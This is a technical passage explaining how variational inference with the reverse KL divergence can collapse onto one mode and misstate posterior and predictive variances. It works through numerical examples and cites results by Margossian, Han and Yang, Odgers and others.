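The reverse KL weights each region by the probability that q gives it. If q has probability 0.1 in a region where the posterior has only 0.0001, that region adds about 0.1 × ln 1000 = 0.69 to the divergence. If the two probabilities are swapped, q nearly misses a tenth of the posterior, but the region contributes only 0.0001 × ln 0.001, or about −0.0007. Where the posterior is exactly zero, any probability in q makes the divergence infinite, so q must be zero there too, which is called the zero-forcing property.

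Missing a region still raises the divergence indirectly, because q has to put that probability somewhere else. If q exactly copies one part of the posterior that holds a share s of the total probability, the divergence is −ln s. Ignoring half the posterior therefore gives a divergence of 0.69, however far away the ignored half lies. The forward divergence, which reverses the roles of p and q, would be infinite if q vanished on the ignored half.

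A single Gaussian fitted with the reverse KL can stretch across two peaks, and the penalty for doing so depends on how improbable the region between them is. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note in a caption that the peaks can still be blurred together if that region is not improbable enough. Some accounts instead present one-peak fits as the automatic result of zero-forcing.

### How far apart must the peaks be?

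A one-dimensional example gives a figure for that distance. Let the posterior be an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −m and m. For a Gaussian q with mean μ and variance v, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\big(v+\mu^2+m^2-1-\ln v\big)-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln\cosh(mw)\big]$$

The last average has no simple closed form but is easy to compute numerically. The table compares the best Gaussian centred between the peaks with an exact copy of one peak. The last column gives the variance of the best Gaussian overall.

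| Distance between peaks, 2m | Posterior variance | KL(q‖p), centred between the peaks | KL(q‖p), copy of one peak | Variance of best Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 7.25 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 5.71 |
| 6 | 10.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 17.00 | 1.87 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

When the two components are 2 standard deviations apart, they merge into a single flat-topped peak, and q is nearly perfect. At 4 there are two distinct peaks, but the best Gaussian still spans both and has 84% of the posterior's variance. The KL divergence of a Gaussian that spans both peaks keeps growing with distance, whereas that of a Gaussian covering only one peak never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. The two are equal at a distance of about 5.6, where the best Gaussian switches from spanning both peaks to covering one. Its variance falls from nearly 7 to about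 1, while the posterior's variance barely changes.

The jump makes this failure different from the one in the previous section, where the variance shrank smoothly as the correlation grew. This example also has only one parameter, so the failure comes from restricting q to a Gaussian, not from leaving out correlations.

An optimiser may not find the best Gaussian. In this example, the Gaussian centred between the peaks is a local minimum at every distance, and Gaussians at the two peaks also become local minima once the peaks are far enough apart. At a distance of 6, a run that starts near the middle can end with a variance of about 7.5, while a run that starts near a peak can end with a variance of 1.05. The model's apparent uncertainty would then depend on where the optimiser started.

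### Independence can also lose a peak

If each factor of q can take any shape, q can match a one-dimensional posterior exactly. With several parameters, assuming they are independent can still make q miss a peak of the posterior. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved conditions under which this happens.

Suppose a posterior over two parameters has one peak at (−m, −m) and another at (m, m). If an independent q covered both peaks equally, each parameter would be negative half the time and positive half the time, so q would put a quarter of its probability in each quadrant. Half of its probability would then fall around (−m, m) and (m, −m), where the posterior has almost none. If the posterior were exactly zero there, the divergence would be infinite for any independent q that gave both peaks some probability, so the best q would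 cover only one peak.

Sheng and colleagues extend the argument to peaks that overlap slightly. For two equally weighted round Gaussian peaks, their bound implies that once m reaches about 3.5, every optimal mean-field q puts at most 1% of its probability in one of the two peaks' quadrants. A better optimiser would not help, because the bound applies to the optimum itself. They also show that if the two peaks do not overlap in either parameter, and the parameters are independent within each peak, the optimum copies the heavier peak, so q would leave out even a peak with 49% of the posterior probability.

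The argument holds only if the peaks differ in at least two parameters. If they lie at (−m, 0) and (m, 0), the parameters are independent under a mixture of two round Gaussians, and a mean-field q whose factors can take any form matches it exactly. The table shows the best fit from each of two common families. In the two-peak rows, the peaks are round, equally sized and far apart.

| Posterior | One Gaussian with full covariance | Independent factors of any shape |
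|---|---|---|
| One peak, correlated Gaussian | Exact | Variances too small |
| Two peaks that differ in one parameter | Covers one peak | Exact |
| Two peaks that differ in both parameters | Covers one peak | Covers one peak |

Adding correlations to q therefore fixes only the problem in the first row. For the last row, Sheng and colleagues propose rotational variational inference, which rotates the coordinates before applying the mean-field assumption. After a 45-degree rotation, the peaks at (−m, −m) and (m, m) differ in only one coordinate, so the rotated approximation can recover both. They leave a general remedy for more than two peaks to future work.

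Choosing a richer family for q does not guarantee that q will cover every peak of the target. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) analyses a two-peaked Gaussian mixture target with a q that is also a Gaussian mixture and could represent the target exactly. Optimisation can still end with q covering only one peak.

### Is it a theorem that the reverse KL underestimates variance?

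MacKay and Bishop remark that the approximation q tends to be compact. This is true for Gaussian posteriors and factorised Gaussian approximations, and Margossian and Saul describe their inequality for the entropy as a formal version of the remark. Many papers make a much broader claim. For instance, *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2021) asserts that minimising the reverse KL underestimates the target's covariance unless the approximating family includes the target.

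A one-parameter example refutes that version. The posterior is a mixture of two normal distributions with the same mean. One has weight 0.6 and standard deviation 1, and the other has weight 0.4 and standard deviation 0.01. Posteriors roughly like this can arise in variable selection, where an effect may be almost exactly zero or may be free to vary. The posterior variance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.60.

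The Gaussian that minimises KL(q||p) has variance 0.93, which is 55% too high. Its divergence is 0.44, compared with 0.88 for a Gaussian that matches the narrow spike. As in the two-peak example, q concentrates on the heavier component and mostly leaves out the other. Here the omitted component made the posterior narrower, so leaving it out raises the variance. Concentrating on one component can therefore make the variance either too low or too high.

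Bishop's claim that factorised approximations "tend" to be too compact is still consistent with this example, but the claim is not enough to determine whether the variance is too low in a particular model.

One apparent counterexample uses a different objective. In *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, Stephenson and Broderick (2016) show a wide Gaussian stretched over a two-peaked posterior. They fitted a Gaussian q with diagonal covariance to a mixture-of-Gaussians posterior p by minimising the forward KL, KL(p||q), so their result is not evidence about the objective that variational inference normally uses.

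Their wide Gaussian does not overestimate the variance either. They derive its variance in each coordinate as the average variance of the components plus the spread of the component means, which is exactly the variance of the mixture. For the two peaks at a distance of 6 in the table above, the forward KL would give the correct variance of 10. The fit is still poor, because its density at the midpoint is about 28 times the posterior's.

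The textbook account of the forward KL also has exceptions. Stephenson and Broderick ran expectation propagation, an algorithm motivated by the forward KL, on 100 points drawn from two clusters. When the cluster means were 2 and 5, the approximation settled on one posterior peak, although the textbook account implies that a forward-KL method should spread over both. When the means were 2 and 2.25, it settled between the peaks. Stephenson and Broderick stress that the algorithm does not necessarily minimise the forward KL, so the experiment alone cannot show what the objective favours.

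They therefore add a theorem about the objective itself, comparing a symmetric q placed midway between the peaks of a symmetric two-peaked posterior with the same q placed on one peak. The midpoint is at least as good if log q is concave, as for a Gaussian, and the peak is better if log q is convex. Their experiment used a Student's t approximation, whose logarithm is concave near the centre and convex in the tails, so the theorem does not cover it exactly. They suggest that the convex tails matter more when the peaks are far apart, which would explain the switch.

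### Parameters and predictions

The textbooks compare approximations of the distribution over parameters, and what they say about predictions mostly defends the reverse KL. Bishop argues that averaging over several peaks gives poor predictions in mixture models, because the average of two good parameter settings is usually not a good setting. For example, if a dataset has clusters at 2 and 5, the posterior has one peak at (2, 5) and another at (5, 2), and their average puts both clusters at 3.5. Murphy also considers the reverse KL more sensible when a single-peaked q has to approximate a posterior with several peaks. The Edinburgh notes *Variational objectives and KL Divergence* make the same objection to using implausible parameters.

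The second peak in this example describes the same two clusters with their labels swapped, so every prediction is unchanged. A mixture with K clusters has K! such peaks, and Blei and colleagues point out that one is enough for finding clusters or predicting new observations. They fitted thirty clusters to a collection of images, which gives about 10³² equivalent peaks. Keeping only one greatly reduces the variance of each cluster's mean but doesn't harm the clustering or the predictions.

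This defence does not apply to peaks that represent different explanations of the data. If the model classifies an unfamiliar image as a 7 under one peak and as a 1 under another, a q that covers only one peak removes the disagreement that mutual information is meant to measure. We cannot tell from the variance of a single weight whether q has lost this disagreement or has only left out a peak that makes the same predictions.

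Blei and colleagues do address predictive accuracy directly. They cite several empirical studies in which variational inference did not necessarily predict worse despite its low variances. The predictive formula in their own worked example shows how this can happen:

$$p(y_{\text{new}}\mid D)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y_{\text{new}}\mid m_k)$$

Here m_k is the mean of q for the centre of cluster k. The formula omits the variances of q, so the prediction would be the same even if they were all a hundred times too small. The omission hardly affects the prediction when each cluster has hundreds of observations, because the uncertainty about a centre is then tiny compared with the scatter of the data around it. Held-out accuracy computed this way cannot be used to check whether the variances are right.

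Bishop comes closer to the question in section 10.3, on variational linear regression, where he derives a predictive variance that depends on the input. But his approximation treats the weights as independent of the unknown precision of their prior, not of each other. It keeps a full covariance matrix among the weights, so it avoids the shrinkage that comes from treating every weight as independent, as mean-field neural networks do. When the weights are treated as independent of each other, the error in the predictive variance depends on the input, and Odgers and colleagues show that the predictive variance can be too large even when the weight variances are too small.

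## How large is the shortfall, and would another objective remove it?

For a Gaussian posterior, the share of each parameter's variance that mean-field variational inference keeps depends only on the correlations between the parameters, and can range from nearly all to almost none. Other objectives give larger variances, and minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(p||q), gives the exact variances. But no independent distribution can match every measure of a correlated posterior's spread, so each objective gets at least one measure wrong.

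### Many correlated parameters

Two parameters with correlation r keep a fraction 1 − r² of their variance. Margossian and Saul extend the result to d parameters in which every pair has the same positive correlation r:

$$\frac{v_i}{S_{ii}}=\frac{(1-r)\,\big(1+(d-1)r\big)}{1+(d-2)r}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the fraction is 75% with two parameters and 55% with ten. It approaches 1 − r as d grows, so at this correlation it never falls below 50%. The next table uses a correlation of 0.9 and also gives the smallest divergence, in nats, that a mean-field Gaussian can reach.

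| Number of parameters | Variance kept | KL(q‖p) | KL(q‖p) per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.90 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4.05 | 0.004 |

With 1,000 parameters, the divergence per parameter is close to zero, yet every standard deviation is less than a third of the correct value. If each parameter has variance 1, the posterior has variance 0.1 in 999 directions and about 900 in the remaining one, along which all the parameters rise and fall together. The mean-field distribution has a variance of almost exactly 0.1 in every direction, so it is nearly right in 999 of them. But the direction it gets wrong accounts for 90% of each parameter's variance. A low value of KL(q||p) therefore does not guarantee accurate variances.

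A mean-field approximation can remove almost all of a parameter's variance even when that parameter is not strongly correlated with any other, so a table of pairwise correlations may not reveal the problem. Suppose 100 independent parameters have variance 1, and one more parameter equals 0.0995 times their sum plus independent noise of variance 0.01. This parameter also has variance 1, and its correlation with each of the others is only 0.1. But the others together determine it almost completely, so its mean-field variance is 0.01, or 1% of the true value.

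### Long memory in a time series

The time-series model of Turner and colleagues, in which each hidden value is λ times the previous one plus fresh noise, has many strongly correlated parameters. A disturbance lasts roughly −1/ln λ steps. With uninformative observations, the mean-field approximation keeps a fraction (1 − λ²)/(1 + λ²) of the true variance. Informative observations narrow the exact posterior, so the approximation has less uncertainty to lose. If every step has an observation whose noise variance equals the long-run variance of the series, the approximation keeps a fraction √(1 − λ²) of the true variance in the middle of a long series.

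| λ | Approximate memory, in steps | Variance kept, uninformative observations | Variance kept, informative observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 14% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

The approximation still loses most of the variance in every row. Turner and colleagues add that the loss grows when each value depends directly on several earlier ones, because q then treats more neighbouring values as known. The divergence is again a poor indicator of this loss. With uninformative observations, it grows by ½ ln(1 + λ²) per step, which is at most 0.35 nats, even as the fraction of variance kept falls towards zero.

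### Why more data need not help

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a model with a fixed number of parameters usually approaches a Gaussian as observations accumulate. This Gaussian is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter setting that makes the data most probable. Its covariance is I⁻¹/n, where n is the number of observations and the Fisher information matrix I measures how much information one observation provides about the parameters. The factor 1/n shrinks every variance equally, so the correlations settle at values set by I. The mean-field variances also shrink like 1/n, so their ratio to the true posterior variances stays fixed.

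For a line fitted to one observation at each of x = 1, 2 and 3, the mean-field approximation keeps 40% of the variance of the intercept and of the slope. With ten observations at each position, it keeps 18%, because the data increasingly outweigh the prior, in which the parameters were independent. As more data are added, the fraction levels off at one seventh. A 95% interval based on one seventh of the correct variance contains the true value only about 54% of the time, however large the dataset.

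The shortfall is worse in models with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities attached to individual observations, such as the cluster that a data point came from. Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, proved that in large samples the mean-field variance of parameter i approaches

$$v_i\approx\frac{1}{n\,\big[I+I_s\big]_{ii}}$$

where I_s is the extra information that the latent variables would provide if someone could observe them. The approximation is as narrow as if both the latent variables and the other parameters were known.

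Han and Yang tested the result on 500 points from three equally likely clusters, each with variance 1, centred at −Δ, 0 and Δ. They compared the mean-field 95% intervals for the centres with those from Gibbs sampling, which draws from the exact posterior by updating a few unknowns at a time.

| Distance Δ between centres | Interval length, outer centre, Gibbs | Interval length, middle centre, Gibbs | Interval length, mean-field |
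|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The mean-field intervals have the same length at every distance between the clusters. That length, 2 × 1.96 × √(3/500), would be correct if we knew which third of the points came from each cluster. The intervals are almost right at a distance of 5, because the memberships are nearly obvious. At a distance of 1 the clusters overlap heavily, and the interval for the middle centre is about a third of the length it should be.

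The centres of these intervals are much more reliable. Han and Yang proved that the mean of q differs from the maximum likelihood estimate by an amount that shrinks roughly like n^(−3/4). The posterior standard deviation shrinks only like n^(−1/2), so the error in the mean eventually becomes negligible by comparison. *Convergence and Asymptotic Normality of Variational Bayesian Approximations* (Wang and Titterington, 2004) proved that the variational estimate converges locally to the true value in a broad class of models with missing values. *Inadequacy of interval estimates corresponding to variational Bayesian approximations* (Wang and Titterington, 2005) concluded that the intervals themselves are inadequate.

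The favorable result for the means does not always hold for time series. Han and Yang assume that the latent variables of different observations are independent, which fails when each latent variable depends on the one before. For linear models of this kind, Wang and Titterington (2004), in *Lack of consistency of mean field and variational Bayes approximations*, proved that mean-field estimates converge to the truth when the noise variances are small enough, but can fail to otherwise.

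Turner and colleagues explain how this kind of bias arises when one estimates a model's parameters, such as λ, by maximising the ELBO. The ELBO is lower than the log evidence by KL(q||p), and this gap is larger where the hidden values are more strongly correlated, so the maximum shifts towards parameters that imply weaker correlations. They simulated more than 10,000 datasets from a small model with λ = 0.9, and every approximation they tried underestimated λ. Keeping some of the correlations in q did not always help. When they estimated the observation noise instead, one partly correlated approximation gave too low a value and another too high, while the mean-field estimate lay between them and was sometimes the most accurate.

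### Three measures of spread, of which q can match one

The variances in these examples are too small partly because of the objective, so a different objective might seem to be the solution. Margossian and colleagues prove that it can be only a partial one. They consider three measures of a distribution's spread:

- the marginal variances, Sᵢᵢ
- the marginal precisions, Λᵢᵢ
- the generalised variance, |S|, which is the determinant of the covariance matrix and fixes the entropy of a Gaussian

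Their impossibility theorem shows that if any parameters are correlated in the posterior, an approximation in which all parameters are uncorrelated can match at most one of the three measures.

A short calculation proves this for two parameters. Let the posterior variances be a and c, with non-zero covariance b. The generalised variance is D = ac − b², which is positive but smaller than ac. The diagonal entries of the posterior precision matrix are c/D and a/D. Let q have variances v₁ and v₂, so its generalised variance is v₁v₂ and its precisions are 1/v₁ and 1/v₂.

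If q matches the marginal variances, its generalised variance is ac, which is larger than D. Its precisions are 1/a and 1/c, which are smaller than the true values c/D and a/D because D < ac.

If q matches the marginal precisions, its variances are D/c and D/a, which are smaller than a and c respectively, again because D < ac. The product of q's variances is D²/(ac), which is smaller than D.

If q matches the generalised variance, then v₁v₂ = D < ac, so at least one variance must be too small. The product of q's precisions is 1/D, which is smaller than the product of the true precisions, ac/D², so at least one precision must also be too small.

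The table applies the three choices to the example with two weights and nine observations.

| Distribution | Variance of each weight | Precision of each weight | Generalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.10 |
| q that matches the variances | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.30 |
| q that matches the precisions | 0.18 | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| q that matches the generalised variance | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.10 |

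For more than two parameters, Margossian and colleagues use Hadamard's inequality, which implies that the determinant of a correlation matrix is below 1 unless all the correlations are zero. The argument involves only covariance matrices, so it applies to any posterior with a finite covariance and to any method of choosing q.

The right measure of uncertainty depends on the purpose. Statisticians usually report marginal variances, while information theorists care about entropy. Margossian and colleagues cite recent evidence that marginal precisions may be the better guide for tuning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in which case ordinary mean-field inference would supply the right values.

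### How the objectives rank

Margossian and colleagues then compare the variances that different objectives return when both p and q are Gaussian and q is independent. One group of objectives, the α-divergences, connects the two KL divergences:

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\alpha}-1\right]$$

As α approaches 0 this becomes the reverse KL, KL(q||p), and as α approaches 1 it becomes the forward KL, KL(p||q). Another group compares the slopes of the log densities, which statisticians call scores:

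$$D_{\text{score}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\big\lVert\nabla\log q-\nabla\log p\big\rVert^2_{\mathrm{Cov}(q)}\Big]$$

The subscript means that the covariance of q weights the squared difference, so the result does not depend on the parameters' units. This is the reverse score-based divergence. The forward version, D_score(p||q), averages over p and weights by p's covariance. Score-based objectives are convenient because the gradient of log p does not involve the evidence.

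For two parameters with correlation r, the solution under each objective has a simple formula. The table gives the resulting variances as multiples of the true variance.

| Objective | Variance returned | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse score-based | (1 − r²)/(1 + r²) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | 1 − r² | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | √(1 − r²) | 0.87 | 0.44 |
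| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forward score-based | 1 + r² | 1.25 | 1.81 |

Margossian and colleagues prove that this order holds for every correlated Gaussian posterior, with any number of parameters. Moving down the list never lowers any parameter's variance and raises at least one. Between the two KL divergences, a larger α gives larger variances, and exactly one α in that range gives an approximation that matches the posterior's entropy. For two parameters it is ½, but in general it depends on the number of parameters and their correlations, so nobody can choose it without knowing the posterior.

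The score-based objectives can give a variance of zero or infinity. In one example, three parameters each have variance 1. The first has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. Minimising the reverse KL gives variances of 0.09, 0.20 and 0.20. Minimising the reverse score-based divergence gives 0, 0.14 and 0.14, so q assigns no uncertainty to the first parameter. Minimising the forward score-based divergence gives an infinite variance for the first parameter and 1.16 for the others.

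The formula for the reverse version shows where the zero comes from. Once the means match, the objective is

$$d-2\sum_i s_i+\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2\,s_i s_j,\qquad s_i=v_i\Lambda_{ii}$$

Here ρᵢⱼ is the partial correlation, the correlation between two parameters when all the others are held fixed, and ρᵢᵢ = 1. Giving each parameter some width improves the objective, but each pair of correlated parameters adds a penalty when both are wide. If a parameter has strong partial correlations with several others, the penalties can outweigh the improvement at any positive width, in which case the best width is zero. This cannot happen with two parameters. Margossian and colleagues report a proof by Chen, Nott and Tan that an unweighted version of the objective avoids this collapse, although it still gives smaller variances than the reverse KL.

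For a Gaussian posterior, neither the KL divergences nor the α-divergences give a zero or infinite variance. The α-divergences with α above 1 overestimate the variances, and their estimates can be larger or smaller than those from the forward score-based divergence. For one posterior with three parameters of variance 1, the forward score-based divergence gave variances of 6.18, 1.40 and 1.63, while the α-divergence with α = 3 gave 2.07, 1.70 and 1.98.

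The forward KL would therefore solve the problem for someone who wants only marginal variances. But minimising it requires averages over the exact posterior, so Margossian and colleagues had to compute the posterior's means and variances first, where necessary from long simulations, and copy them into q. The α-divergences can be estimated with samples from q, but the estimates are very noisy. Even with 10,000 samples per optimisation step, Margossian and colleagues could minimise these divergences only for posteriors with at most ten parameters.

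### Posteriors that are not Gaussian

The ordering has been proved only for Gaussian posteriors. Margossian and colleagues checked it on seven other distributions, but left out the forward score-based divergence because they had no reliable way to minimise it.

| Distribution | Parameters | Are the variances in the predicted order? |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t (heavy tails) | 2 | Yes |
| Skew-normal (asymmetric) | 2 | Nearly |
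| Rosenbrock (crescent-shaped) | 2 | Yes |
| Credit-risk regression | 25 | Yes |
| Eight Schools | 10 | No |
| Household radon levels | 91 | No |
| Stochastic volatility | 103 | No |

Eight Schools is a standard test model that estimates the effect of a coaching programme at each of eight schools and the spread of those effects. The effects must lie close together when the spread is small but can vary widely when it is large, so the posterior is shaped like a funnel, which a Gaussian with fixed widths fits badly. The radon model has a similar structure. Most of the Eight Schools variances departed from the predicted order, though many only slightly. The entropies of the approximations followed the predicted order in every case, apart from slight deviations for the skew-normal that may be numerical error. Margossian and colleagues could not compare these entropies with the true ones, which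 are hard to compute for such posteriors.

Margossian and Saul (2023) compared ordinary mean-field inference with long simulations on six non-Gaussian posteriors. The mean-field variances were too small on average in all six cases, although some were too large in a version of Eight Schools. For the five posteriors from statistical models, the average shortfall was close to that for a Gaussian with the same covariance. The sixth posterior was a mixture of well-separated peaks, where q fit only one peak and the shortfall was much larger.

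They also bounded the loss of entropy, using the fact that no distribution with a given covariance has more entropy than a Gaussian. The loss was at most 0.15 nats per parameter in a regression with three parameters, and about 0.03 or less in models with 102 and 305 parameters. The low figures for the larger models don't show that the individual variances are accurate, because in the example with equal correlations the loss per parameter was tiny even though the variances were ten times too small.

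### What variational inference recovers exactly

Variational inference can recover some features of the posterior even when q has the wrong shape. In *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, Margossian and Saul (2025) study approximations made by shifting and stretching a fixed distribution, such as Gaussians with different means and covariances. They prove two results about minimising KL(q||p), each depending on a symmetry of the posterior.

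The condition for recovering the mean is even symmetry, which means that the posterior has a centre μ and the same density at μ + z as at μ − z for every z. The fixed distribution must have the same symmetry about its own centre. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the centre of q is minus the average slope of log p under q. The slopes at μ + z and μ − z are equal and opposite, and q weights them equally when it is centred at μ, so they cancel and the derivative is zero. If log p is also concave everywhere, and strictly concave in some region, no other centre is optimal. q does not need to match the posterior's tails or correlations, so the argument covers mean-field approximations.

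Recovering the correlations requires stronger conditions. The posterior must have elliptical symmetry, meaning that its contours are ellipsoids with the same shape and centre, and log p must be concave as before. The fixed distribution must be spherically symmetric, and q must be free to stretch in any direction, which rules out the mean-field family. Under these conditions q has exactly the right correlation matrix, but all its variances may be wrong by a common factor. For example, the best Gaussian for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, has the right centre but only 79% of the variance. Assuming independence can't cause this shortfall, because there is only one parameter.

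If the target's log density is not concave, the correct mean can be a worse choice than nearby values. For a target with two peaks at −10 and 10, each with variance 1, moving a Gaussian of similar width slightly away from the correct mean of 0 in either direction lowers the divergence. But concavity is not always necessary. Student-t distributions lack it, yet in Margossian and Saul's numerical experiments a mean-field Gaussian still found the mean of one with a correlation of 0.9, and a full-covariance Gaussian found the correlations of others with ten parameters.

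Real posteriors are rarely exactly symmetric, but they can come close when there are very few data or very many. Margossian and Saul fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a symmetric prior. The variational mean agreed with the mean from long simulations with no observations and with 128, but not with four. With no data the posterior is the symmetric prior, and with 128 observations it is nearly Gaussian.

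The choice of parameters also affects the error. The usual version of Eight Schools uses the effect at each school as a parameter. An equivalent version uses each school's deviation from the average, measured in units of the typical spread, which removes most of the funnel. Margossian and Saul measured the error in the mean relative to the posterior standard deviation or the size of the mean, whichever was larger. The average error was 0.68 for the usual version and 0.004 for the equivalent one.

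## Does too little uncertainty about the weights mean too little about the predictions?

No, a mean-field approximation can understate the variance of every weight and still overstate the predictive variance at inputs like the training data. This happens even for the line through three points, where the exact predictive variance at x is 0.625 − 0.5x + 0.167x². The mean-field approximation leaves out the covariance between the intercept and slope, and its predictive variance is 0.25 + 0.067x².

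| x | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 (observed) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.29 | 0.52 | 1.77 |
| 3 (observed) | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.92 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 12.29 | 6.92 | 0.56 |

The mean-field variance is too large between x = 0.92 and x = 4.08, a range that contains all three observations, and too small everywhere else. Near the data, errors in the intercept and the slope mostly cancel, and the term −0.5x accounts for this. Leaving it out adds more variance there than the approximation removes by shrinking the variances of the two parameters.

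Odgers and colleagues proved that something similar happens in Bayesian linear regression generally. In their model the output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus Gaussian noise of known variance σ². The prior is spherical, meaning that the weights are independent with mean 0 and the same variance, 1/α. Because q has the same mean as the posterior, the two distributions make the same average prediction, and only their variances differ. Odgers and colleagues compare the variances with the ratio

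$$R(x)=\frac{\sum_i v_i x_i^2}{x^{\top}S\,x}$$

R is the mean-field predictive variance at x divided by the exact predictive variance at x. The approximation is overconfident where R is below 1 and underconfident where R is above 1.

### Which inputs get too much variance

In the two-weight example, nine observations lie at (1, 1)/√2. Both weights have a mean-field variance of 0.18, so the mean-field predictive variance is 0.18 at every input of length 1. The exact predictive variance depends strongly on the input's direction.

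| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2, observed direction | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| (1, 0), one weight alone | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| (1, −1)/√2, unobserved direction | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

R exceeds 1 only for inputs within about 17 degrees of the observed direction, which is a fifth of all directions. For test inputs spread equally over all directions, the approximation is overconfident on average, as textbooks would suggest. This is because, if the components of x are independent with variance 1, the average of xᵀSx is the sum of the weight variances, and no mean-field weight variance exceeds the exact one. Here the averages are 1.10 for the exact posterior and 0.36 for the approximation.

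Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field predictive variance is never too small for an input along the first principal component of the training data, the direction in which the data vary most. With a spherical prior, the more the data vary along a principal component, the smaller the posterior variance there, so the first principal component has the smallest posterior variance. Each mean-field weight variance is a weighted harmonic mean of the posterior variances along the principal components, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. The mean-field predictive variance at an input of length 1 is a weighted average of the weight variances, so it is also at least that large. The mean-field and exact variances are equal if, for instance, the first principal component involves only one weight.

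The overestimates and underestimates are linked because R averages exactly 1 over the axes of the posterior's ellipsoid. In the two-weight example, these axes are the observed and unobserved directions, with R = 1.82 and 0.18. In the proof, each product Λᵢᵢvᵢ equals 1, so the products sum to d. This sum is the trace of the precision matrix times the mean-field covariance matrix, and a trace is the same in any set of perpendicular axes. Along the posterior's own axes, the terms of the trace are the values of R, so these also sum to d. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for the result.

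The errors can differ in severity even when the average is 1. In the example, the approximation overstates one variance by a factor of 1.8 and understates the other by a factor of 5.5. With many weights, the identity also allows R to be slightly below 1 along most axes and far above 1 along the remaining one.

### The average over the training inputs

The main theorem concerns a test input drawn at random from the training inputs. Let X be the matrix with one training input per row. The posterior precision is the prior precision plus the information from the data, so

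$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^{\top}X=\Lambda-\alpha I$$

For any covariance matrix C of the weights, the average predictive variance over the N training inputs is the trace of XᵀXC divided by N. Substituting the identity gives

$$\frac1N\operatorname{Tr}(X^{\top}X\,C)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big[\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda C)-\alpha\operatorname{Tr}(C)\Big]$$

The first trace equals d for the exact posterior, because Λ is the inverse of S. It also equals d for the mean-field approximation, by the argument that made R average 1. Only the second trace differs, so

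$$\text{average mean-field variance}-\text{average exact variance}=\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{N}\sum_i\big(S_{ii}-v_i\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

The variance missing from the weights therefore determines how much extra variance the approximation gives to the training inputs. In the two-weight example, the weights are missing 0.74 in total, and a ninth of that is the extra 0.08 that raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.18. For the line, the parameters are missing 0.475, and a third of that is the extra 0.16 that raises the average variance at the three observations from 0.40 to 0.56.

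The theorem is about an average, so the approximation can still be overconfident at some training inputs. Suppose the two-weight example had a tenth observation, at (1, −1)/√2. The mean-field variance would become 0.167 everywhere on the unit circle, while the exact variance would be 0.1 at the first nine inputs and 0.5 at the tenth. The approximation would overstate the average variance over the ten inputs (0.167 instead of 0.14), but its variance at the tenth would be only a third of the correct value. The approximation can therefore be overconfident on a rare kind of training example, as we expect it to be on unfamiliar inputs.

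The proof that R averages 1 works for any Gaussian posterior, so it doesn't need a spherical prior. The training-input theorem extends to priors that give independent weights different variances, because each missing variance then has its own factor α. A prior that correlates the weights can reverse the theorem's conclusion. For example, if the first nine observations were already included in the prior and the tenth were the only training example, the mean-field variance would be too small at that training input.

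### Many weights and one direction of data

Odgers and colleagues then consider an extreme case in which all the training inputs lie along a single diagonal direction in d dimensions. To extend the two-weight example, suppose nine observations lie at (1, 1, …, 1)/√d. Each adds 1/d to the precision of each weight, so every mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 9/d). The exact predictive variance is still 0.1 in the observed direction and 1, the prior value, in every perpendicular direction.

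| Weights, d | Mean-field variance | R, observed direction | R, perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

With 1,024 weights, the approximation has almost the same variance as the prior everywhere. The observations determine one sum of the weights quite precisely but contain very little information about any single weight. A mean-field distribution can only represent information about each weight separately, so it loses nearly all the information about the sum. Its means are still correct, so the approximation predicts the right value with far too much uncertainty.

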